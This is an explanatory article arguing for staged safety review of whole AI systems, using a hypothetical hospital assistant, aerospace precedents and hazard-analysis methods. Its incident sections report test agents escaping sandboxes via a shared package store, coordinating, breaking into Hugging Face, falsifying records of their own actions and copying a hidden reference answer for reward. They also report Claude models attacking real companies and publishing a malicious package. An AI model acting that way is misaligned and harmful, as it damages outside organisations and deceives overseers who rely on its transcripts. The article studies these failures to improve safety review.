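# Staged safety review of whole AI systems before full deployment

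## What a whole-system safety review is

A whole-system safety review examines a complete system, including the people who run it and the place where it works, to find out how it could cause harm and decide whether it may go into wider use. In artificial intelligence (AI), the complete system includes the model, which is the trained program that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. It also includes the tools the model can operate, the data that reaches it, the software safeguards around it, its operators and users, and the setting. A staged review repeats the examination at set points, the first while the system is still a proposal and the last before full deployment.

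Engineers have reviewed weapons and spacecraft this way for decades. AI evaluation has instead concentrated on the model, as Xia and Zhu (2024) point out in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*. In their parking example, a good score for a car's object recognition does not make the car safe, because the car also has to steer and avoid those objects.

### A hospital assistant

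A hypothetical AI assistant for hospitals reads patient records, proposes medication orders and places them after a nurse approves. A software company builds the assistant around a large language model, which it licenses from the developer that trained it. The company adds written instructions that describe the model's job, a data feed that copies in the patient's record (current drugs, allergies, weight, recent blood results) and a connection to the hospital's ordering software. A dose filter blocks any order above a fixed limit for the drug. An approval screen shows the nurse each proposed order with a short reason, and a log records each proposal and what the nurse did with it.

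The system also involves people. A doctor is responsible for the patient's treatment and decides which orders a nurse may approve. A pharmacist fills the order. Technicians maintain the data feed, and a manager decides which wards use the assistant and at what hours. The patient takes the drug and probably never sees the screen. In Xia and Zhu's terms, the developer is the producer, the software company the provider, the hospital the deployer, the nurse a user and the patient an affected entity. Each knows things the others don't. The developer doesn't know how many patients one nurse covers at night, and the hospital can't see what went into the model's training.

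Each piece of the assistant is a component. A component-level evaluation tests one component on its own, such as the model on medical exam questions or the dose filter on sample orders. The system includes all the components, the people and the ward. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) also counts personnel, facilities, data and services as parts of a system, alongside hardware and software.

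A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad conditions, leads to harm. A penicillin order awaiting approval for an allergic patient is a hazard. It causes harm only if the nurse approves it, the pharmacist fills it and the patient takes it. A hazard can arise without any broken part. The patient may have mentioned the allergy an hour ago to a doctor who has not yet typed it in, in which case the feed, the model and the filter have all worked as their makers intended.

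### Tests, hazard analyses and reviews

Testing, risk assessment and safety review are different activities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An organisation can do any one of them without the others.

In a test, someone runs the system and measures what it does. A tester might feed the hospital assistant a thousand old records and count the wrong doses. A hazard analysis needs no running system. Analysts reason about how harm could happen, and they can start from a sketch on paper, asking what happens if the feed is an hour behind or if two nurses open the same order. In a review, a body with authority weighs the test results and the analysis, then approves the system, attaches conditions or refuses. A developer that publishes benchmark scores has reported tests, but it hasn't held a review until someone with the power to refuse approval has examined the results.

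The order of the work also matters. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the usual steps of a safety assessment in order: hazard analysis, an estimate of how likely and how bad each hazard is, protections, written safety requirements, and the design. Engineers then check the system against its requirements, so their tests cover only hazards that someone has already thought of. If nobody on the team imagined the untyped allergy, it won't be in the requirements and nobody will test for it.

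A stage is a period of development or use with its own limits on what the system may do and who may use it. A gate is the decision point between two stages. Under NASA's rules for systems engineering (NASA, 2023), a review board examines the project at a gate and reports its findings. A named official, the decision authority, then decides whether the project may enter the next phase. In a small organisation, the same people may do both jobs.

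### Where staged review comes from

The military version of this practice dates back to at least the 1970s. The contents list of *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) includes development phases, a section on safety milestones and reviews, and a preliminary hazard analysis, followed by analyses of the subsystems and then of the system. The 2012 edition keeps this sequence. The department issued a first change to that edition, also titled *System Safety*, in 2023.

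Under the 2012 edition, a contractor lists hazards soon after work on the concept begins, drawing on accident reports and lessons from similar older systems. The preliminary hazard analysis builds on that list. In it, the contractor works from the concept, before detailed design, to give a first description of the hazards and the protections they require, and an initial rating of each risk. The contractor has to consider interfaces, the operating environment, operators' errors, and software commands that are unrequested, mistimed, the wrong size or missing. For the hospital assistant, these command failures add four entries before anyone writes code: an order nobody asked for, a dose that arrives after the patient has already had it, a dose ten times too large, and an order that never reaches the pharmacy.

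Later, a subsystem hazard analysis examines the components, and a system hazard analysis looks for hazards that arise where components meet in the integrated design. Both analyses treat the human as a component that receives inputs and produces outputs. If a contract invokes the standard without naming a specific task, only the definitions and general requirements are binding, so neither analysis is required.

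The general requirements do tie hazard analysis to decisions, though. Programmes must present their current hazards at technical reviews, and the proper authority must accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. If the risk is rated serious or higher, a representative of the users must formally agree first. That threshold is fairly low, since the Department of Defense rates the risk of a fatal mishap as serious even when the mishap is unlikely but possible.

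NASA's contribution is the sequence of reviews. NASA requires more of them than appear here, but these carry the main decisions:

- The mission concept review decides whether the need is real and whether the proposed concept could meet it.
- The system requirements review decides whether the written requirements answer that need.
- The preliminary design review decides whether the preliminary design meets the requirements at acceptable risk, so that detailed design can start.
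- The critical design review decides whether the detailed design is mature enough to build, assemble and test at full scale.
- The readiness reviews come last and decide whether the finished system and its operators may begin work; for the flight readiness review the team must bring its test results and the final certification for flight or use.

US defence programmes follow a similar process. In the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the requirements review makes sure the developer understands the requirements and is ready to begin the initial design.

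A review of this kind happens when the work is ready for it. NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria* describes entrance criteria as the activities and products that a team completes before a review can begin. NASA contrasts its reviews with calendar milestones, such as a quarterly progress meeting. In principle, a project that has not finished its preliminary design cannot begin its preliminary design review, whatever the date.

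### Carrying the stages over to AI

An AI system also goes through stages, though developers differ on which ones they treat as gates. The table pairs each stage with the spaceflight review closest to the decision made at the end of that stage.

| AI stage | What happens | Nearest review | Question at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A team proposes the assistant and sketches its parts | Mission concept and system requirements reviews | Should software propose drug orders here at all, and with what protections? |
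| Training | The developer trains a general model on a large body of data | Preliminary design review | Is this model a sound basis for the system? |
| Post-training | Further training shapes how the model answers, refuses and uses tools | Critical design review | May the developer's staff use it for real work? |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff use the model before outsiders have it | Operational readiness review | May a restricted group outside have it? |
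| Limited release | One ward uses the assistant under restrictions | Flight readiness review | May every ward have it? |
| General release | The whole hospital uses the assistant | Reviews after launch | What change would send it back to an earlier gate? |

The military rule that someone accepts the risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard carries over well to AI. A developer that adopted it would have to make the first such decision before internal deployment, because staff would be exposed to the model then, and a model with access to the company's own computers can do damage there long before a customer sees it.

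The timing of spacecraft design reviews carries over badly to AI. A spacecraft team finishes a design, has it reviewed and then builds it. AI developers design and build a model at the same time by training it, so a board that meets after post-training is reviewing a model that already exists. The closest equivalent to a spacecraft's design drawings is a plan for the data and computing power to be used in training.

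A model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody writes down what it should do in each situation. According to the National Academies, data specifies the correct functioning of a learned component, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. A board that reviews a language model therefore can't compare it with a full specification, as a critical design review does with a valve, and has to rely on tests of a sample of its behaviour.

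US Navy engineers ran into this problem when they tried to apply MIL-STD-882E to machine learning. The standard grades software by how much control it has over dangerous functions and how bad a mishap could be, and the top grade calls for analysis of the code itself. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) worked through a fictional programme in which two robots deliver hazardous packages. They concluded that existing methods could not analyse a trained system in that way, and that testing every input would take far too long even for small systems. They proposed giving the learned part less autonomy, with another safeguard between its output and the harm. In the hospital, the dose filter and the nurse are that safeguard. Relying on the nurse is a concern because the Department of Defense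 ranks procedures and training as the least effective kind of protection and advises against relying on them alone where a mishap could kill.

A spacecraft also has a specific mission, whereas the developer of a general model sells it for thousands of uses. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers need a specific purpose to identify a system's hazards and work out how dependable it has to be. They treat the learned parts as untrusted black boxes that need outside checks, and say regulators should look at the deployed system and its context as well as the model. Their two-page position paper reports no experiments, and many AI researchers would reject its further claim that aligning opaque models is an intractable problem, but the argument about purpose doesn't depend on that claim. For example, a developer reviewing the bare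 model can check whether it gives dangerous medical advice, but would have to know the ward to ask what happens when a patient's allergy field is an hour out of date.

A whole-system safety review of AI can borrow the order of its questions from spaceflight and defence reviews, as well as the idea of a body that can refuse approval. But it cannot offer the assurance that a spacecraft team gets from checking a finished design against a full specification.

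### The claim in four premises

The argument for staged review of whole AI systems depends on all four of the claims below, so a reader can accept some of them and still reject the conclusion.

1. Some hazards exist only in the whole. If separate tests of the model, the filter and the screen would reveal every hazard that matters, a review of the whole system adds cost and little else.
2. A method can find them. Hazards could exist in the whole and still escape everyone who looks. One candidate is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another.
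3. Reviewers can find them early, while a change to the design is still cheap. This is where learned behaviour hurts most, since much of what the model will do is unknown until it exists.
4. The review keeps its force under pressure. Its rigour, meaning how likely it is to find the hazards that are there and to act on what it finds, has to survive a launch date and a budget. The pressure does not come only from outside the room: NASA has its boards judge cost and schedule at the same preliminary and critical design reviews where they judge risk.

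## Why tests of the parts can miss hazards of the whole

Whoever tests a component chooses its inputs. A tester who runs the hospital assistant's model on a thousand old patient records decides which records to use and what they contain. On the ward, the records come from the data feed, and a good test score doesn't show how the model will handle them.

Every component-level result therefore depends on a condition. The model proposes safe doses if the record is right, the dose filter stops dangerous orders if the danger lies in their size, and the nurse catches mistakes if the screen shows enough to recognise them. Testing one component more thoroughly cannot show whether its condition holds, because that depends on the other components. This is the argument for the first of the four premises, that some hazards exist only in the whole system.

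### Reliable parts and safe systems

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it doesn't hurt anyone. She argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An assistant that crashes twice a shift may be no danger to patients if the doctor then writes the order by hand, while one that never crashes can place the wrong order every time.

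One of Leveson's examples is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open. The crewman responsible for closing them was asleep in his cabin, and the captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light showing whether they were open. The car deck had no dividers, which let vehicles drive on and off easily but also let water run across the whole deck. Investigators thought that if the ship had been moving more slowly and in deeper water, people on the car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them. Separate groups decided the ship's design, the harbour's design, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each group made sensible decisions with the information it had, but none knew how its decisions affected the others. Leveson concludes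 that "safety is a system property, not a component property".

The ferry is an imperfect example, because most people would count a sleeping crewman as a failed part. But the open bow doors sank the *Herald* only in combination with other factors. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the argument to AI in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They dispute the assumption, which they consider widespread but rarely stated, that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. They think this assumption explains why companies spend so much on red teaming, in which people attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. They think it also explains why policymakers keep looking for an amount of training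 computation above which a model becomes risky enough to regulate.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model lacks the facts it would need to judge whether an output is safe. A pharmacist setting the dose filter's limit needs to know what dose of a heart drug would kill an adult, but a poisoner could ask the bare model the same question in the same words. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument most strongly about misuse, but it also applies to accidents. A model cannot tell from a blank allergy field whether the patient has no allergies or the doctor hasn't entered them yet.

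### Two failures on the ward

In the first case, the hospital's record system sends each patient's weight in pounds and the model reads the number as kilograms. A patient who weighs 154 pounds, or about 70 kilograms, needs 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, which is 350 milligrams. The model takes the weight as 154 kilograms and proposes 770 milligrams. The dose filter blocks orders above 1,000 milligrams, so this one passes, and the nurse sees a dose that fits the weight on the screen.

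Every component met its specification. The record system sent weights in pounds, as its specification requires. The model did its arithmetic correctly and would have scored perfectly on test records in kilograms. The filter would catch the mistake only in patients over 200 pounds, because only their doses would exceed its limit, so it would miss nearly every child.

Anyone who followed one real record from the feed to the finished order, and checked the dose against the patient, would quickly find the mismatch. The specifications were at fault, and a line about units would have fixed them. But someone has to read both specifications side by side to notice that the line is missing, and the people who test each component separately have no reason to do so.

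In the second case all the connections work. The model errs in 1% of orders, and the nurse misses 10% of errors. If the two are independent, meaning that the nurse is no more likely to miss the model's errors than any others, the share of orders that go wrong and get past her is

1% × 10% = 0.1%.

In 10,000 orders, the model makes 100 errors, the nurse catches 90 and 10 slip through.

Now suppose that the model errs because an allergy is missing from the record. The nurse checks the order against the same record and approves it. If all the model's errors are of this kind, she misses all 100, and 1% of orders go wrong, even though neither she nor the model has become worse at the job. The combined error rate depends on her miss rate for the orders the model gets wrong, which a hospital doesn't measure if it tests her and the model separately.

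Even a partial overlap lets many more bad orders through. If missing records cause a fifth of the model's errors, the nurse misses all 20 of those and 8 of the other 80, so 28 bad orders get through instead of 10. If missing records cause half the errors, 55 get through. Suppose the developer then fixes every error that does not come from a missing record. The model's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which will look excellent on a benchmark, but the number of bad orders that get past the nurse falls only from 55 to 50.

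The dependence can also help the hospital. If the model's mistakes are typically glaring, the nurse may miss fewer than 10. The hospital can't learn from separate tests whether the dependence helps or hurts.

### Starliner's clock

Boeing developed the Starliner capsule under contract to NASA to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first orbital test flight, which was uncrewed, launched on 20 December 2019 on an Atlas V rocket from United Launch Alliance (ULA). The capsule was supposed to set its mission clock from the rocket's in the last part of the countdown, once the rocket had the correct time. Instead it read the time about 11 hours before launch, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020).

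The capsule's clock was hours off, so after separating from the rocket it skipped the engine burn that should have put it into a stable orbit. After some trouble with the radio link, controllers in Houston sent the commands manually. By then the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station, and it landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

Boeing had tested the software at length. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, programme manager John Mulholland said his engineers divided the mission into segments and tested each one. They also ran a joint simulation of the launch with ULA, but it stopped when the capsule left the rocket. The missed burn was due about half an hour after liftoff, and Mulholland said the simulation would have exposed the error if it had continued for some minutes longer. Nobody ran the whole mission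 from launch to docking in a single test, which would have taken more than 25 hours.

After the missed burn, engineers searched the rest of the code while the capsule was still in orbit and found a second error. The service module, which carries the thrusters, separates from the crew module before re-entry and has to steer clear of it. Its controller had the wrong map of thrusters and valves, so the service module could have rammed the crew module and damaged the heat shield. Boeing had tested this software too, but with a software stand-in for the controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for thruster firings. The stand-in also lacked the right map, much as the nurse had the same incomplete record as the model, so the test missed the error. Flight controllers sent up a correction before re-entry.

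NASA and Boeing's joint review ended with 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. One was to run an end-to-end test before every flight, using as much of the real flight hardware as possible, as ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) reported. NASA also decided to revisit every cause of hazard at the interfaces between Starliner's systems.

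A full run on the ground would probably not have caught the flight's third problem, a poor radio link that NASA traced to radio interference. The capsule had trouble locking on to NASA's relay satellites 37 times, and 36 of those were over northern Europe and Russia. Engineers testing software in a laboratory would have no reason to reproduce the radio conditions there.

Mulholland denied that his team had taken shortcuts and said that hindsight made the omission look obvious. He said in Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week* that testing by segment was not unique to Boeing, but conceded that his team had not recognised how sensitive the mission was to the clock. Engineers decide where to end a test based on what they think matters. The Starliner engineers had a mistaken belief about the whole mission, and no test of a segment would correct it.

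The comparison with AI is limited because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Starliner's code did not change between runs, so its clock error would have appeared in any simulation that ran long enough. One clean end-to-end run is therefore much weaker evidence for the hospital assistant than it would have been for the capsule.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards on its public products because they would have hidden what the models could do.

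As a safety measure, OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer with restricted access to anything outside it, and intended the agents to have no contact with one another or with the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them a shared package store, which could go online to fetch packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the store's design does not explicitly keep its users apart. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

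The store connected the agents, so the sandboxes did not isolate them. Agents used the store to leave one another messages and to get online. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

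OpenAI was measuring what each agent could do on its own task. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents as a group reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An evaluation that scores one agent at a time would miss this. OpenAI makes a similar point about computer security in its technical report, where it says that agents can combine weaknesses into attack routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

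The benchmark also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

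The people who supervised the tests were part of the system too, and they had seen pieces of the problem for weeks:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents that were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July on a rebuilt one.

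According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after the agents had finished with Hugging Face. A test of the alerts alone would have passed, since the alerts of 27 June and 5 July both fired.

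This account of the warning signs depends on OpenAI's own report, which Wijk and colleagues did not try to confirm. They spent six days at the company and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to review about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the three investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from redactions they note in the text.

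### The same model in different surroundings

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the production version of ChatGPT's harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps) and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

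Unlike in the hospital cases, the bare model here looks far more dangerous than the product. A developer that judged ChatGPT by the bare model would therefore overstate the hazard. But it would badly understate the hazard of its own test laboratory if it judged the laboratory by ChatGPT. The break-in came from the laboratory, which a safety review of only the product would not have covered.

The figure calls for caution because OpenAI was measuring its own product after an embarrassing event. OpenAI reports how far the rate can drop, which may be well above the typical reduction. The figure also covers the harness and the prompt together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

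The evidence about groups of agents is an even weaker measurement, because Wijk and colleagues were reconstructing an accident. A controlled experiment would give the same agents the same tasks, once separately and once with a shared channel, and compare the results.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. Developers use such transcripts to check what an agent has done. A monitoring tool that performs well on accurate transcripts may do worse on ones the agent has altered, and testing the tool alone on sample transcripts would not reveal this.

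### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

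In the tests, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, and says that neither company knew the machines were online.

This is similar to the case of the pounds and kilograms. Anthropic was testing the model's hacking skill with instructions that made sense for a sealed network. The actual network would have been harmless with a model that knew it was online and knew which targets were off limits. Anthropic accepts that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped to expose the problem sooner.

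Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation. One of its grounds was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
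- An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers this closer to a failure of the test set-up and its operation than of the models' alignment. As the developer, it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is also complicated by the fact that all three models had the same false information, but only one stopped when it worked out the truth. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison, and says that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short whatever the model believed.

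### How far the premise holds

A general-purpose model is used in many different systems, so there is no single whole system to review. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a context of use such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, from the "upstream" safety of a general model. The upstream developer can't inspect the thousands of hospitals, banks and schools that use its model, most of which it will never hear of.

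The developer can still review the systems it runs or commissions, including its test laboratories. Both of the AI incidents above happened in such systems. The software company and the hospital can review the assistant if the developer tells them what it knows about the model's weaknesses. Some uses will get no review. If a person downloads a model and runs it at home, for example, most of the protection has to come from the model.

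*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some hazards do come from the model itself. It holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that choosing between them takes judgement. A model that can explain how to make a bomb, one of the upstream concerns that McDermid and colleagues mention, brings that ability to every product that uses it.

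The Hugging Face incident supports the reply. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent got into where OpenAI kept the hidden reference program, copied the program into its own answer and received a reward, which reinforced the cheating. Better training would have reduced the hazard everywhere the model was used, which a review of a single ward could not do.

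So the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's post claims too much. But the premise requires only that some hazards arise from the whole system, and the incident supports that too. If a sandbox is truly sealed, a model that tends to cheat can do little harm outside it. The hazard came from combining that model with a store that connected it to other agents and the internet.

The cases are much weaker evidence of how often a whole-system review would have helped. They were included because something went wrong. They leave out systems whose makers tested only the parts and had no trouble, and systems whose makers reviewed the whole and still missed the hazard.

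Leveson herself argues that investigators have considerable freedom in choosing what to call the cause of an accident. Before a crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot entered one letter into the flight computer where he needed four, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for the crash, including pilot error, poor training, charts that didn't match the computer and the lack of an international standard. By the same reasoning, an analyst who expects to find bad interactions at Zeebrugge will probably find them.

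Anthropic's review is better in this respect because it also covered the runs in which nothing happened. The company looked at 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six in which it broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. But that rate isn't enough to tell how many of the break-ins a review beforehand would have prevented, or how many test environments had an open connection that no model misused.

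None of this refutes the first premise, which is only that such hazards exist. One mismatch between pounds and kilograms is enough to establish that. Whether whole-system review is worth its cost is a separate question, and to answer it, researchers would have to start a comparison before anyone knows the outcome. For example, they could plant known faults in a set of AI systems and count how many each kind of review finds.

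The premise also matters more for some systems than for others. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part quickly affects the rest. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) think this too pessimistic, because designers can loosen the coupling. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors that don't interact, limited the ways controllers can hand aircraft to each other, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

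Tests of the parts are more informative in a system like that, because a fault in one part has few ways of reaching another. The hospital could copy this approach by having the pharmacist ask the patient about allergies instead of reading the same record as the nurse. One missing entry would then no longer mislead everyone. But OpenAI had also designed its evaluation to keep the agents apart, and the package store connected them anyway. A developer that wants to rely on component tests has to check the connections between the components first, including unplanned ones.

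## How a hazard analysis of the whole system is done

Before anyone can check the connections in a system, analysts have to do a hazard analysis, in which they list the connections and work out how each could lead to harm. The second premise, that a method can find the hazards of the whole system, depends on how well this analysis works. There are two kinds of method. In a bottom-up method, analysts suppose that a part fails and trace the effects up to the whole system. In a top-down method, they start with the harm and work back to its possible causes.

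### Starting from a part

The best-known bottom-up method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1950s. Analysts list the parts of the system and the ways each could fail (its failure modes). They then work out what each failure would do to the rest of the system and how to prevent it. For the hospital assistant, one line of their worksheet might deal with the data feed. If the feed stops, the model keeps working from the last record it received and may repeat a drug the patient has already had. The remedy is an alarm that sounds when the feed stops.

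FMEA suits pumps and valves because engineers know from experience how those fail, but it is harder to apply to software. In *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, Teikari (2014) reviewed four methods for VTT, Finland's technical research centre, with nuclear control systems in mind. Teikari notes that the failure modes of software are generally unknown and that FMEA gives analysts no guidance on finding them. Language models are even harder to analyse, because they can produce a plausible but wrong order in countless ways.

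FMEA can also miss hazards that involve no failure, such as the allergy that nobody typed in, because all its questions start from a failure. Expertise only partly makes up for this. A careful team might add a line for a blank allergy field, but the method would not prompt them to.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, gives analysts more prompts. They pair guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure to identify possible deviations, then discuss the causes and effects of each. Engineers in South Korea adapted the method for the software of a reactor protection system. Their checklist included the question of what would happen if an input had the wrong physical unit, which would have exposed the hospital's mix-up of pounds and kilograms. Teikari puts the smallest workable team at four people and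 expects a study to take several weeks.

### Starting from the harm

A fault tree, a method from 1962, works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to its causes. Analysts write the event at the top, connect it to its causes with AND and OR gates, and break those causes down until they reach events they don't need to explain further.

Suppose the top event is that a penicillin order for an allergic patient gets past the nurse. The assistant must propose the order and the nurse must approve it. The assistant might propose it because the record lacks the allergy (R) or because the model overlooks an allergy that is there (M). The nurse might approve it because the record lacks the allergy (R again) or because she misses one that is there (N). If + means "or" and × means "and", then

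top event = (R + M) × (R + N) = R + (M × N).

The right-hand side lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. In the two sets here, either the model and the nurse both make a mistake, or the record lacks the allergy, which is enough by itself.

Analysts can add probabilities if they have data. If the record lacks the allergy in 0.5% of cases, the model overlooks it in 1% and the nurse misses it in 10%, then about 0.6% of these orders get through. Missing record entries account for about five-sixths of them, so the hospital should fix the record first. The analyst has to enter the missing allergy on both sides of the tree as the same event. An analyst who treated it as two independent events, one affecting the model and one affecting the nurse, would multiply 1.5% by 10.5% and get about 0.16%, roughly a quarter of the correct figure.

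A fault tree can represent a hazard in which no equipment breaks, provided the analyst already knows about the hazard. The method doesn't help choose the top event, which is the outcome the tree analyzes, and trees for large systems become unmanageable. Teikari adds that some causes fit badly into a tree, such as a poor management decision years before the accident.

### The idea behind STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is also a top-down method, but its analysts look for unsafe commands, whether or not a part has failed. They treat the system as a set of controllers, which can be people, teams or programs. A controller gives commands, called control actions, and receives feedback on the results. It also has a process model, which is its picture of whatever it controls, such as the nurse's beliefs about the patient. If this model is wrong or out of date, the controller can follow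 its instructions perfectly and still give a dangerous command.

Teikari describes an STPA of a steam valve in the EPR, a nuclear reactor design. The designers had classed one of the controllers as unrelated to safety, but the analysts found that it could slow the valve's closing by giving the operator false feedback. An engineer who examined only the safety-rated parts would have had no reason to look at that controller.

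Leveson and the engineer John Thomas set out four steps for the method in a 2018 handbook. All four can be applied to the hospital assistant.

### Four steps on the ward

The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. The main one here is that a patient dies or suffers an injury. They then name the hazards that could lead to it:

- Unsafe order: an order stands that would harm the patient it names.
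- Missing order: a patient who needs a drug has no order for it.

A full analysis would include other losses, such as a leak of private records. The analysts also draw a boundary around what they can change. It includes the screen, the feed and the ward's routines, but not the model's training, because neither the hospital nor the software company controls that.

The second step is a map of who controls what, and what feedback comes back.

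| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ward manager | Turns the assistant on or suspends it | Staff complaints and summaries of the log |
| Doctor | Decides which orders the nurse may approve; enters allergies in the record | What the patient and the nurse report |
| Nurse | Approves or rejects a proposed order | The approval screen and the record |
| Assistant | Places, renews and cancels orders | The copy of the record from the data feed |
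| Dose filter | Blocks orders above a fixed limit | The dose in the order |
| Pharmacist | Fills or queries an order | The order and the record |

The map already shows where needed information could be missing. News of an allergy reaches the nurse, the assistant and the pharmacist only if the doctor types it in. The dose filter receives the dose but not the patient's weight, so it cannot detect an overdose for a child. The assistant can tell that a patient has had a drug only if someone records it and the feed copies the entry in time.

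In the third step, the analysts ask whether each control action would be unsafe if it were missing, given wrongly, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stopped too soon or continued too long. *Demonstration of Integrated Hazard Analysis for Digital Reactor Trip Systems* (Shorthill, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies these questions to a command that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If the command is missing or late in an emergency, the reactor may overheat. If it comes when nothing is wrong, the plant stops generating power. The question about duration did not apply because it concerns only actions that continue over time.

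Four of the hospital's control actions produce the following table, with the resulting hazard in brackets.

| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Given at the wrong time | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant places an order | The nurse approves an antibiotic but the assistant never places the order (missing order) | The assistant orders penicillin for an allergic patient (unsafe order) | The assistant places the order after a nurse has given the dose by hand (unsafe order) | The assistant keeps renewing a drug that the doctor has stopped (unsafe order) |
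| Nurse approves an order | An urgent order waits while she is with another patient (missing order) | She approves a dose worked out from a weight in the wrong unit (unsafe order) | She approves before the blood result that the dose depends on (unsafe order) | Does not apply |
| Dose filter blocks an order | It passes an overdose for a child because its limit suits adults (unsafe order) | It blocks a large dose that the patient needs (missing order) | It blocks the order after the pharmacist has filled it (unsafe order) | Does not apply |
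| Manager suspends the assistant | The assistant stays on while the feed is down (unsafe order) | The manager suspends it on a night with nobody free to write orders by hand (missing order) | The manager suspends it only after a run of wrong orders (unsafe order) | The manager turns it back on before technicians have repaired the feed (unsafe order) |

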